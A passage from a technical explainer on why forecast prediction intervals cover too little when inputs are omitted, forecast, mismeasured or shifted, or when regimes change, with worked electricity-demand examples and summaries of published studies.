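Φ((2.77 − 2)/1.41) − Φ((−2.77 − 2)/1.41) = Φ(0.55) − Φ(−3.37) = 71%

Almost all the misses are now on the high side. If the model had included z and the utility had known its new values, coverage would have stayed at 95%.

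Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, compare the average forecast errors of two economic models, one that includes an outside input whose future values are known and one that omits it. The two averages differ by the input's coefficient times the change in its mean, which is 1 × 2 = 2 in the example above. If the mean does not change, omitting the input adds nothing to the average error, even when other parts of the economy change.

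They illustrated the result with a simulated series that depends on its own previous value and on z. They fitted models to 100 observations and made five one-step forecasts. Without z, the intervals were wider and the outcomes stayed inside them. They then changed the series' dependence on its own past just before the forecasts began. When all the means were zero, the outcomes still stayed inside the intervals. When the series had a non-zero mean, the forecasts failed badly, and including z made almost no difference. This was a single simulated series with very few forecasts, so it only illustrates the algebra.

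The result is about the average error. Coverage also falls if the errors become more spread out, even when the mean of z stays the same. The spread would increase if the factory's activity became more erratic, or if its relationship with the inputs in the model changed.

### When the missing input's relationship with the others changes

So far, z has mostly been unrelated to x. Now suppose the factory is busiest in hot weather, so x and z have a correlation of 0.8. Both still have mean 0 and variance 1. For a given x, z averages 0.8x, so the fitted slope is β + 0.8 instead of β. Gruber and colleagues show that, in general, the fitted effects of the included inputs also contain the effect of a missing input, to the extent that they are related to it.

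The temperature now accounts for part of the factory's effect, so the intervals are shorter. Only the part of z that x cannot predict remains in the errors. Its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the total error variance is 1.36 and the half-length is 2.29, compared with 2.77 when x and z were unrelated.

If the factory switches to a product that it makes mainly in cold weather, the correlation could become −0.8. The true relationship between demand, temperature and factory activity has not changed, but the model's slope is now wrong. On average z equals −0.8x while the model still assumes 0.8x, so the forecast is off by 1.6x. The error variance becomes 1.6² + 0.36 + 1 = 3.92, and coverage is Φ(2.29/1.98) − Φ(−2.29/1.98) = 75%. Smaller changes in the correlation do less damage:

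| Correlation in the test period | Error variance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 1.36 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 89% |
| 0 | 2.64 | 84% |
| −0.8 | 3.92 | 75% |

Temperatures have the same distribution as before in every row, so a system that monitors the model's inputs for unusual values would raise no alarm. Even a record of z on its own would look normal. The average error is also zero, because the forecast is too high on hot days and too low on cold ones. The forecaster can detect the problem by comparing the errors with x. With the correlation at −0.8, coverage is still 95% at x = 0, but it is 72% at x = 1 and 22% at x = 2.

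*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines American mortgages made to borrowers with weak credit (subprime loans) before the 2008 financial crisis. Models of default used "hard" information, such as credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, but not "soft" information, such as a loan officer's impression that an applicant might soon lose their job. While lenders kept many of their loans, they had a reason to collect soft information and turn down the worst applicants. After 2000 they sold far more loans to investors, who could not verify soft information and would not pay for it, so lenders had less reason to collect it. Borrowers with a given credit score became riskier on average.

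Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults from 2001 onwards, and the errors grew as lenders sold more loans. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information matters most, and smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets. In a separate test, they fitted a model to part of the early period and predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero, even though that model also lacked soft information. This suggests that the first model failed because lenders changed their behaviour, and not just because it left out soft information.

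The evidence is indirect, because the data don't record the soft information. Rajan and colleagues infer its role partly from interest rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using anything else. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Seru, Rajan and Vig add that lenders had an incentive to favour loans that looked good on the characteristics investors could see, even when other characteristics suggested lower quality. The study measured errors in predicted defaults, not interval coverage, but an interval around the model's forecast of total defaults would have been centred too low. Checking credit scores alone could not have revealed this.

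A missing input that affects both x and y can reverse the sign of the slope the model learns. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated several places with different average values of such an input. Within each place y rose with x, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope.

They also looked for signs of this problem in eight real datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission and food stamps. In all eight, the relationship between inputs and outcome differed from place to place. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because different local rules could change the relationship without any missing input affecting x. The estimated sizes are also unreliable, since seven of the eight are around 2 on a scale that cannot exceed 1 for a yes-or-no outcome.

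Reddy and colleagues' comparison of models with fewer and more inputs is more useful. Using every available input, instead of only those with a clear causal effect, raised one method's average accuracy from 81% to 85% in familiar places and from 70% to 77% in new ones. The extra inputs may partly stand in for missing ones. The researchers did not measure interval coverage.

### Missing inputs that change slowly

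An omitted input that moves slowly can also cause undercoverage if the training period is short, even when the input's long-run behaviour does not change. Most of its effect during training is then constant and becomes part of the intercept, so the residuals contain only a small part of its variation.

Suppose again that γ = 1, the variances are 1 and z is unrelated to x, but each day's z now equals 0.99 times the previous day's value plus a small random step. Half of any deviation from average then takes about 69 days to fade. Within a 50-day training period, the expected variance of z around its average for that period is only 0.15, although its long-run variance is 1. The forecaster estimates s² as about 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 and uses a half-length of 2.10.

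On the first day after training, z is still close to its recent values, and coverage is about 94%. A year later, z could be anywhere in its normal range. The error variance is then 2.85, made up of 1 from z's long-run variance, 0.85 because z's average during training differed from its long-run average, and 1 from noise. Coverage falls to about 79%. With 1,000 days of training data, the residuals would contain 82% of z's variance, and coverage a year later would be about 93%.

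House prices were probably an input of this kind in mortgage models. They rose across the United States from 1997 to 2000, so loans from those years gave little evidence of what borrowers would do when prices fell. When Rajan and colleagues repeated their test with house-price changes as an input and a training period that moved forward over time, about half of the prediction error remained. The half that disappeared is a rough guide to how much of the failure came from house prices and outdated training data, though the test does not separate the two.

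Because z moves slowly, misses also come in runs. Even if the training period is long enough to give the interval the correct half-length of 2.77, the intervals miss on 22% of days when z is near 2. Nearly all of these misses are on the same side, and this can continue for weeks. A firm that could withstand one bad day in 20 may not survive several in the same fortnight. With the 50-day training period and a half-length of 2.10, the intervals would miss on 46% of days once z had risen to 2 above its training average.

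## When inputs must be forecast or are measured with error

Prediction intervals from a demand model that includes temperature can have worse coverage than those from a model that leaves it out. The model with temperature usually trains on recorded temperatures but has to run on forecast ones, so its residuals don't include the error in those forecasts. When temperature is left out, the residuals at least include its effects.

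The standard regression prediction interval treats future inputs as known, even when it accounts for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warns that this makes intervals "erroneously narrow" when a model forecasts an outcome from its assumed drivers, unless the forecaster knows or controls those drivers. A shop knows its own prices for next month, but not the weather or its competitors' prices.

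### How much variance an uncertain input adds

Suppose that

y = α + βx + ε

where y is demand, x is temperature and ε is noise with variance σ². The utility has only a temperature forecast x̂. Its error, u = x − x̂, has mean zero and variance σᵤ². If the utility knew the coefficients exactly, it would forecast α + βx̂, and the error would be

y − (α + βx̂) = β(x − x̂) + ε = βu + ε

If u and ε are independent, the variance of this error is σ² + β²σᵤ². Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, gave formulas for the general case, in which the forecaster also has to estimate the coefficients. With one input and n training observations, the variance is:

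forecast error variance = σ² + β²σᵤ² + σ²/n + Var(b) × [(x₀ − x̄)² + σᵤ²]

Here b is the estimated slope, x₀ is the actual future temperature and x̄ is the training average. The last two terms are the usual allowance for error in the estimated coefficients, slightly enlarged by σᵤ². They shrink with more data, but only a better temperature forecast can reduce the term β²σᵤ².

As an illustration, suppose each extra degree adds 20 megawatt-hours to demand, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the temperature forecast has an error with a standard deviation of half a degree. In units of 10 megawatt-hours, β = 2, σ = 1 and σᵤ = 0.5. Ignoring the small parameter terms, the variance is 1 + 2² × 0.5² = 2. An interval that ignores the input error still has a half-length of 1.96, and its coverage is

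Φ(1.96/√2) − Φ(−1.96/√2) = 0.917 − 0.083 = 83%

The correct half-length is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77, or 27.7 megawatt-hours. Coverage depends heavily on the quality of the temperature forecast:

| Standard deviation of temperature error | Error variance | Coverage if ignored | Half-length needed (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 19.6 |
| 0.25 degrees | 1.25 | 92% | 21.9 |
| 0.5 degrees | 2 | 83% | 27.7 |
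| 1 degree | 5 | 62% | 43.8 |

Errors of this size are realistic. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) compared three temperature forecasts for France. The differences between them had standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74 degrees. If two forecasts had independent errors of equal size, a standard deviation of 0.57 for their difference would imply a standard deviation of 0.57/√2 = 0.40 degrees for each forecast's error. The true errors are probably larger, because any error the forecasts share cancels out of the difference.

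With several inputs, the forecaster also has to allow for correlated errors. A forecast that is too warm may also be too sunny. Suppose a second input contributes as much error variance as temperature does. If the two errors are independent, the total variance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If their contributions to demand have a correlation of 0.8, the total variance is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, and an interval that assumes independence covers 89%. With a correlation of −0.8, the errors partly cancel and the total variance is 1.4.

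The forecast error is not exactly normal even when each of its components is. The forecaster multiplies an estimated slope by a forecast input, so the error includes the product of two errors, and the product of two normal variables is not normal. *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic* (McCullough, 1996) proposed using a bootstrap instead of the normal formula. A bootstrap generally refits the model many times to resampled data, forecasts each time with new draws of the uncertain quantities, and takes the interval's limits from the percentiles of the results. In McCullough's simulations, the bootstrap intervals could reach approximately nominal coverage.

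But the product is often tiny. If the utility has 50 training days whose temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, Var(b) is 1/1,250, and the product adds 0.25/1,250 = 0.0002 to a variance of 2. The product matters more when the training record is short or the input varied little during it. A curved relationship between input and outcome can make the errors much less normal than the product does.

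### Realised inputs and forecast inputs

Economists have long separated these two sources of error by forecasting twice. An ex post forecast uses the actual input values, and an ex ante forecast uses the forecaster's guesses. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error*, used the difference between the two to measure the error from wrong guesses in large models of the American economy.

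In models whose equations feed back into each other, β has to be the input's total effect after that feedback. For example, if households spend 60% of any extra income, a $10 billion error in forecast government spending causes an error of $10 billion/(1 − 0.6) = $25 billion in forecast national income, because one household's spending becomes another's income. The β in the variance formula is therefore 2.5, even though government spending has a coefficient of 1 in the national income equation.

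Good coverage in an ex post test is therefore weak evidence about the coverage of intervals that a forecaster could have issued at the time. An older comparison shows how much the two kinds of forecast can differ. In *Neural Network Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Daily Power Consumption*, Azzone and Baviera (2021) fitted a small neural network to daily household electricity demand in New England from 2009 to 2011 and forecast every day of 2012. They first gave the network the actual temperatures of 2012, then replaced these with 2,000 simulated series built from short blocks of weather from earlier years.

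| Temperatures used for 2012 | Coverage of 95% intervals | Root mean squared error | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 95.8% | 8.10 GWh | 1.74% |
| Simulated | 94.0% | 28.99 GWh | 6.01% |

Coverage barely changed, because the intervals in the second row were much wider. The gap between 15 misses and 22 in a single year is too small to mean much. But if the utility had kept intervals sized for errors of 8.10 when its real errors were 28.99, coverage would have been roughly Φ(0.55) − Φ(−0.55) = 42%, assuming normal errors of constant size. The second forecast was also no more accurate than a model that used only the calendar and a trend, which had a root mean squared error of 26.69. Nobody can forecast the temperature of a particular day many months ahead, so a good model of how demand responds to temperature did not improve the point forecasts.

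The loss is much smaller one day ahead. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested two pretrained forecasting models on a district heating network in Munich, using 208 day-ahead forecasts. When forecast temperatures replaced measured ones, the root mean squared error rose by 7.4% for TabPFN-TS and 10.1% for Chronos-2. The paper does not report coverage for this test, but if the errors were normally distributed, increases of that size would reduce a 95% interval's coverage to about 93%. The forecast temperatures were hindcasts, meaning forecasts generated afterwards for past dates, so the result could differ in live use.

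For some outcomes, input error hardly matters at any useful horizon. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, cite studies of an American power-outage model in which weather-forecast errors contributed only marginally to the total error. Most of the error came from predicting faults from the weather, so in the notation above, σ was large compared with βσᵤ.

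Input errors can also build up over several steps when an outcome depends on its own past. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, simulated a series driven by its own two previous values and an outside input. They forecast the series with known inputs and with forecast inputs, and based the interval widths in each case on that case's past forecast errors. The 90% intervals covered almost exactly 90% of outcomes in both cases, but three steps ahead, forecasting the inputs made the intervals 8% wider when the input was fairly predictable and 97% wider when it was not.

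The 97% follows from the equations of the less predictable version. One step ahead, noise and input error each contribute a variance of 1. Three steps ahead, noise contributes 1.66 and input error 4.67, because a wrong input at the first step also affects the outcome's next two values. At that horizon, 90% intervals computed as if the inputs were known would have covered about 60% of outcomes.

### Inputs measured with error

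An input can be wrong even when nobody has to forecast it. Sensors drift, surveys have sampling error, and statistical agencies publish early estimates that they later revise. The effect on coverage depends mainly on whether the training data contained the same kind of error.

Suppose a retailer forecasts its sales growth from growth in national income. The true coefficient is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and true income growth also has a standard deviation of 1 point. The income figures contain independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the retailer trains on these noisy figures, the estimated slope shrinks to 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, and the residual variance is 1 + 2² × 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.8. The table shows the results for each combination of training and forecasting data, assuming a long training record and normal errors.

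| Income figures in training | Income figures in use | Slope | Half-length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 2 | 1.96 | 95% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 1.6 | 2.63 | 95% |
| Exact | Noisy | 2 | 1.96 | 83% |
| Noisy | Exact | 1.6 | 2.63 | 99% |

For forecasting sales from noisy income figures, a slope of 1.6 is better than 2. Keeping the slope at 2 and widening the interval to allow for the noise would require a half-length of 2.77 instead of 2.63. Statisticians usually treat the smaller slope as a bias, and it is one if the aim is to measure the effect of income on sales.

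The 95% in the second row is still marginal coverage. When true income growth is 3 points above average, the retailer's forecast is on average 1.2 points too low, and coverage is about 87%. Misses are more common in booms and slumps, when the retailer most needs the forecast.

The third row describes a common mistake with economic data. An analyst fits a model to today's database, where most of the history has been revised, and then forecasts from the latest quarter, for which only an early estimate exists. Testing the model on the same database will not reveal the problem, because the test uses revised figures too. The analyst needs the figures as agencies first published them.

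Not all measurement errors reduce the slope. *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) distinguishes errors that add noise to a variable from errors that remove part of its true movement. For example, an early estimate can miss a real rise in income because some of the data have not arrived. This second kind of error in an input does not shrink the slope the way noise does, but the missing movement still adds to the forecast error. If the model is trained on revised figures, its interval again leaves out this source of error.

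The same mismatch arises in machine learning weather models. Many train on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, but real forecasts have to start from an estimate of the current weather made at the time. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) points out that this difference can persist for as long as the model is in use. To address this, *WeatherMesh-3* (2025) trained first on reanalysis and then on real-time estimates.

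Sometimes the input is the wrong data. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) tested seven models with and without weather records, and all seven did worse with them. This was probably because the models had learned to rely on weather data that did not match the actual weather during the test period. The test measured accuracy and the quality of the whole forecast distribution, but the same fault would also make a 95% interval less reliable.

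Prediction intervals also cover too little when forecasters fill in missing inputs and ignore the uncertainty in those estimates. In *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data*, Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2026) deleted about 30% of the power readings from a year of Serbian solar data, in blocks of several weeks. They then used four models to forecast the next hour's output from the previous 24 hours. When they filled each gap with a single estimate and treated it as real, the 95% intervals covered 74% to 85% of actual outputs, depending on the model.

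They then filled each gap several times, with random draws from hours that had similar sunlight, and made a forecast from each version. With B versions, the variance is:

total variance = average model variance + (1 + 1/B) × variance of the B forecasts

The first term corresponds to σ² and the second to the effect of the uncertain input. With five versions of both the training and test data, coverage rose to between 85% and 93%. Most of the improvement came from using multiple versions of the test data. For the random forest, which had the lowest coverage, this raised coverage from 74% to 84%, and adding multiple versions of the training data raised it only to 85%. The remaining shortfall probably has another cause, since the researchers estimated the model variance from training residuals, which are often very small for random forests. They do not report coverage with complete data, which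 would have shown whether there was another cause.

### Training on archived forecasts

The simplest way to allow for input error is to train the model on the kind of inputs it will receive when forecasting. For each past day, the utility looks up the temperature forecast it had at the time and uses that in place of the recorded temperature. The residuals then contain βu as well as ε, and the slope adjusts to the quality of the forecasts. The utility also doesn't need to assume the two errors are independent. If weather forecasts tend to be poor on stormy days, when demand is also erratic, the residuals include both errors as they occurred together.

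This approach is common in energy forecasting. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026), for example, uses day-ahead forecasts from several weather providers as the inputs to models of Belgian offshore wind farms.

The main difficulty with basing intervals on archived weather forecasts is that this requires a long archive of comparable forecasts at each horizon, and weather providers keep improving their models. If most of the archive has temperature errors of 1 degree and the current forecasts have errors of 0.5, the utility's intervals will be far too wide. For their French data, De Vilmarest and colleagues used only 2021 and 2022 to choose the weights for combining three weather sources, because the older forecasts no longer represented what the providers were producing.

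An interval with the same width every day also covers too much on days when temperature is easy to forecast and too little on days when it is hard. The same happens when a missing input affects how noisy the outcome is. De Vilmarest and colleagues made one demand forecast from each of three weather sources and averaged them. They reduced the problem by letting the spread of the errors depend on how far apart the three forecasts were.

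Compared with a simpler model that used only one weather source, the full model reduced the quantile loss, a penalty for placing a quantile too high or too low, by 21% at the 1% quantile and 17% at the 99% quantile. Without the disagreement between forecasts as an input, the reductions were 18% and 11%. All the versions were well calibrated on average, so the benefit came mainly from making intervals wide on the right days.

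### Simulating input errors through the model

The alternative is to fit the model to recorded inputs and add the input uncertainty when forecasting:

1. Draw a possible future series for the input. It can come from past weather, from the current forecast plus a past forecast error, or from an ensemble, a set of weather forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.
2. Run the model on that series and add a random draw of the model's own noise.
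3. Repeat this many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the limits.

Simulation is especially useful when the relationship is not a straight line. Suppose demand is lowest, at 500 megawatt-hours, when the temperature is 18 degrees, and rises by 20 for every degree above or below that because people use heating or air conditioning. The forecast is exactly 18 degrees, with an error of 0.5, and the noise is still 10. Any error in the temperature forecast means higher demand, so the average outcome is about 508. An interval of 480.4 to 519.6 covers 83%, as in the first example, but demand is above it 16% of the time and below it less than 1%. Simulation gives limits of about 486 and 532. This interval covers 95% and is shorter than one that extends 27.7 either side of 500.

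A utility can also switch to a new weather provider without waiting years for an archive, and it can produce intervals for next year, for which no useful temperature forecast exists. For such long horizons, Azzone and Baviera simulated weather in whole weeks, because drawing each day separately would have lost the tendency of hot days to follow hot days.

The method's weakness is that the simulated errors must match real ones in size and in how they occur together. Maia and colleagues ran all 50 members of a weather ensemble, along with a single high-resolution forecast, through their model of network faults. One or two days ahead, the spread of such an ensemble is often slightly larger than the actual forecast errors, so they had to correct for it. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) also starts from an ensemble,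 with 51 members, and statistically corrects the resulting solar power forecasts.

For day-ahead forecasts with a few years of comparable archived inputs, training on the archive is usually safer because it requires fewer assumptions about the errors. For long horizons or strongly curved relationships, simulation is hard to avoid. A forecaster who simulates can still check the interval widths with a rolling-origin evaluation on whatever archive exists.

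## When observed inputs move away from the training data

In input shift, also called covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. For example, a utility may have to forecast demand in a hot summer with a model fitted to mild ones. Its prediction intervals can then cover too little even if it has every input it needs, measured exactly.

Input shift reduces coverage only when the intervals cover some input values less well than others. Marginal coverage is the average of the coverage at each input value, weighted by how often that value occurs, and a shift changes only the weights. If the model has the right centre and spread at every input value, coverage is 95% at each one, and the average stays at 95% after any shift. But the utility's intervals in the first section covered 98% of ordinary days and 68% of very hot ones, which averaged 95% when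 one day in ten was very hot. If three days in ten are very hot, coverage falls to 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 68% = 89%, with the same intervals and the same customers.

*SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov et al., 2026) gives an extreme example of a harmless shift. If a model's forecast is off by exactly one unit at every input, an interval extending one unit either side still covers the outcome when the inputs move to an entirely different region. Coverage falls only if the model's errors vary with the inputs in a way its intervals don't reflect. This happens when the model has the wrong functional form, or when the noise is larger at some inputs than at others.

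### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the outcome is x² plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the analyst fits a straight line. With plenty of data the fitted line is x − 1/6, so the average error at x is

bias = x² − (x − 1/6) = x² − x + 1/6

Over the training range the mean square of this bias is 1/180, or 0.0056. It ends up in the residuals, just as the effect of an omitted input does. The residual variance is 0.04 + 0.0056 = 0.0456, which makes s 0.213 and the half-length 0.418. The coverage formula then gives:

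| x | Average outcome | Forecast | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (average) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 89% |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.6% |

A shift within the training range barely reduces coverage here. If all the new inputs fall between 0.8 and 1, coverage is still about 94%. Coverage drops substantially when the model extrapolates, because the bias grows quickly outside the training range and the residuals don't reflect it. A test on held-out data from the training range would show 95% coverage and miss the problem.

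The standard regression formula widens intervals for inputs far from the training average, but only to account for error in the estimated slope. With 100 training observations, it makes the interval at x = 1.5 about 6% wider, and coverage there is still only about 1%.

A more flexible model can do worse than the straight line outside the training range. Tree-based models, such as random forests and gradient boosting, divide the inputs into small ranges and usually predict a constant within each. With enough data, such a model would fit x² almost perfectly between 0 and 1, and the half-length of its prediction interval would be close to the ideal 0.392. Beyond 1, it would keep predicting about 1. At x = 1.2, its bias would be 0.44 and its coverage about 40%, compared with 52% for the straight line.

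*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports failures of this kind in engineering data. It compares 12 methods of producing 95% intervals on seven datasets. In five of these, the methods were trained on one part of an input's range and tested beyond it. The table shows how much the typical error (root mean squared error) grew for the median method. As an illustration, the last column shows what a correct 95% interval would cover if its length stayed the same and the errors were normal and centred on zero.

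| Outcome | Training range | Test range | Growth in error | Coverage at unchanged length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times | 84% |
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days | 3.6 times | 41% |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 times | 27% |
| Wear in a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times | 11% |
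| Resistance of a yacht's hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 times | 2% |

The last column averages 33%. Actual coverage was higher, averaging 46% over the 11 methods that always gave an interval, partly because some of them produced longer intervals in the new range.

For buildings with 40% glazing, two of the tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the same value they had learned at 25%. The actual average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' intervals covered between 2% and 4% of the actual values for these buildings, and none in the yacht data. Some of these methods used conformal prediction, which did not help because it set the interval's width from errors inside the training range.

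Gaussian processes, by contrast, estimate their own uncertainty, which grows with distance from the training data. One version covered every outcome in the turbine data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes, which made them useless to an engineer. How fast the intervals widen depends on a setting called the kernel. Lawal and colleagues chose it by testing candidates on held-out training data. Replacing the default kernel this way raised coverage from 8% to 48% on the buildings and lowered it from 100% to 80% on the turbine.

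Tuning was equally unreliable for the other methods. Across all the severe shifts in the study, a setting's improvement on training data had a correlation of only 0.04 with its improvement on the new data. An engineer who has to extrapolate needs either another reason to trust the model's shape, such as a physical law, or a few measurements from the new range.

### Noise that differs across inputs

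A model's intervals can be centred correctly at every input and still lose coverage. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) simulated an outcome whose mean is zero at every x but whose standard deviation is 1 + x, so cases with high x are harder to predict. They used 500 calibration cases to set one half-length for all intervals, aiming for 90% coverage.

When x was evenly spread between 0 and 1, the intervals had a half-length of 2.51. Shifting the test inputs towards easy cases, so that x averaged 0.29, raised coverage to 94.6%. Intervals set on the easy cases needed a half-length of only 2.13, so the original ones were 18% longer than necessary.

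Reversing the shift causes undercoverage. If a forecaster sets the half-length at 2.13 on easy cases and then meets evenly spread ones, coverage at a given x is

Φ(2.13/(1 + x)) − Φ(−2.13/(1 + x))

This falls from 97% at x = 0 to 71% at x = 1, and its average over evenly spread inputs is 84%.

| Inputs used to set the length | Inputs in use | Half-length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 2.51 | 90.0% |
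| Even | Mostly easy | 2.51 | 94.6% |
| Mostly easy | Mostly easy | 2.13 | 90.0% |
| Mostly easy | Even | 2.13 | 84% (calculated) |

Intervals whose length scales with the noise avoid this problem. An interval with half-length 1.645 × (1 + x) has 90% coverage at every x, so it keeps 90% coverage however the inputs shift. Over evenly spread inputs, its half-length averages 2.47, slightly less than the constant 2.51.

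The difficulty is learning how the noise varies. In the mostly easy distribution, only about one case in 600 has an x above 0.8, so a calibration set of 500 would probably contain at most one. The forecaster would have to assume that the noise pattern at low x continues at high x, which is also extrapolation, but of the spread instead of the centre.

Lawal and colleagues also tested milder shifts, in which the new inputs were concentrated at one end of the range but still overlapped with the training data. Coverage for a conformal method with constant-length intervals fell from 95% to 89% on average, and to 79% in the worst subgroup of each dataset. A conformal method that scaled its intervals by a Gaussian process's estimated uncertainty still covered 94% on average, and 90% in the worst subgroup. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uneven noise, because the two methods also made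 different point forecasts, and the relationship between inputs and outcome could have changed in two of the seven datasets. But the results are consistent with the simulation, and they show that variable-length intervals can help when the new inputs are not too far from the training data.

### Shifts that did not reduce coverage

In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) found both harmful and harmless shifts in five real datasets, on subjects including aircraft noise, wine quality and crime. For each dataset, they trained models on 200 cases, then selected test cases so that some input values became much more common. By a standard estimate, the shifts were large enough that the 200 training cases were only as useful as about 50 for judging errors on the new inputs.

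One of the tested methods, the jackknife+, refits the model once for each training case, leaving that case out, and bases the interval on the errors for the omitted cases. Its target coverage was 90%, and it made no correction for the shift. Its coverage fell below the target on the aircraft noise data. On data about wave energy converters, it lost no coverage at any level of shift. On data about superconductors, it lost a lot of coverage with a random forest but very little with a neural network.

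Prinster and colleagues conjecture that coverage falls when the shift makes hard-to-predict cases more common, and that it may hold up otherwise. A case can be rare in training and still be easy to predict. They left the conjecture for others to test, but the weighted average at the start of this section supports most of it. If "hard to predict" means that the error often exceeds what the interval allows, a larger share of hard cases must lower coverage. Forecasters still have to check in each application whether the inputs that are becoming more common are also the hard ones.

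The superconductor result suggests that coverage under shifted inputs depends on the model as well as the data. The random forest may have performed poorly because it cannot extrapolate a trend beyond its training data, but the experiment did not test for the cause.

Forecasters who know how the input distribution has changed can give more weight to past errors from cases like the new ones. This corrects only for input shift, and it requires enough similar past cases.

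### Steel from an unfamiliar source

In practice, inputs rarely shift while everything else stays the same. Volkov and colleagues studied models that predict the tensile strength of steel, the stress it can bear before breaking, from its composition and heat treatment. Their main dataset had 1,636 records covering 594 grades of steel. They used a conformal method based on gradient boosting to produce nominal 90% intervals, and tested the intervals by withholding different parts of the data from training.

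| Withheld from training | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average length (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

A random split puts records of the same grade, from the same source, in both the training and the test data, so it is a fair test for a steelmaker predicting another batch of a familiar grade. On records from a new source, the intervals missed more than six times in ten. They were only 9% wider, far too little to offset the larger errors.

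Input shift probably explains some of this, because a new source can contain unfamiliar compositions and treatments. But the relationship between the inputs and strength may also have changed. Two laboratories could test the same steel in different ways and record different strengths, or a source could omit a treatment detail that affects strength.

For new sources, the root mean squared error of a similar gradient-boosting model was 277 megapascals. If the errors had been normal and centred on zero, intervals extending 206 megapascals either side of the forecast would have covered about 54%, well above the actual 37.6%. The same calculation for random records gives 90%, close to the actual 91.0%. The gap for new sources could arise if the forecasts for some of them were consistently too high or too low. Errors centred on 250 megapascals with a standard deviation of 119 would have the same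 root mean squared error, but coverage would be 36%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the intervals also varied in length from case to case. Even if the errors were consistent, they could come from either extrapolation or a changed relationship.

Volkov and colleagues also ran a simulation with 12 groups of cases, fitting a linear model to an outcome whose relationship with the inputs was partly curved. Coverage was 90.6% when they withheld random cases and 54.3% when they withheld two whole groups. Coverage with whole groups withheld had a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points over 20 runs, so it depended heavily on which groups were withheld. Each group had its own typical inputs and its own constant added to the outcome, so even in this simulation, withholding groups changed both the inputs and their relationship with the outcome.

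Coverage alone cannot identify the type of shift, and the new inputs alone may not identify it either. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, points out that different changes in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes can produce exactly the same inputs. In the simplest case, the inputs are unrelated to the outcome, so all the outcomes could rise without any change in the inputs. No amount of training data can rule this out, so the engineer has to measure the strength of some steel from the new source and see how the errors vary with its composition and treatment.

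## When the regime changes after fitting

A regime change is a change, after fitting, in the level, relationships or variability that a model learned from its training data. Input shift leaves all of these alone and changes only which inputs turn up. In the electricity model

y = α + βx + ε

a new customer that uses the same amount of power every day raises the level, α. If households buy more air conditioners, each extra degree adds more to demand and the coefficient β rises. If a factory starts running its machines at irregular hours, without using more power overall, the noise ε becomes more variable. In each case the utility goes on issuing intervals based on the old values.

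### How each change lowers coverage

Suppose the utility's forecast errors had a standard deviation of 10 megawatt-hours in training, so its 95% intervals extend 19.6 either side of the forecast. If demand then rises by 15, or 1.5 standard deviations, coverage is

Φ(1.96 − 1.5) − Φ(−1.96 − 1.5) = Φ(0.46) − Φ(−3.46) = 68%

If the level stays the same but the standard deviation doubles to 20, coverage is 67%, as in the first section's example.

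The two coverage figures are almost the same, but the misses are very different:

| | Level rises by 15 | Standard deviation doubles |
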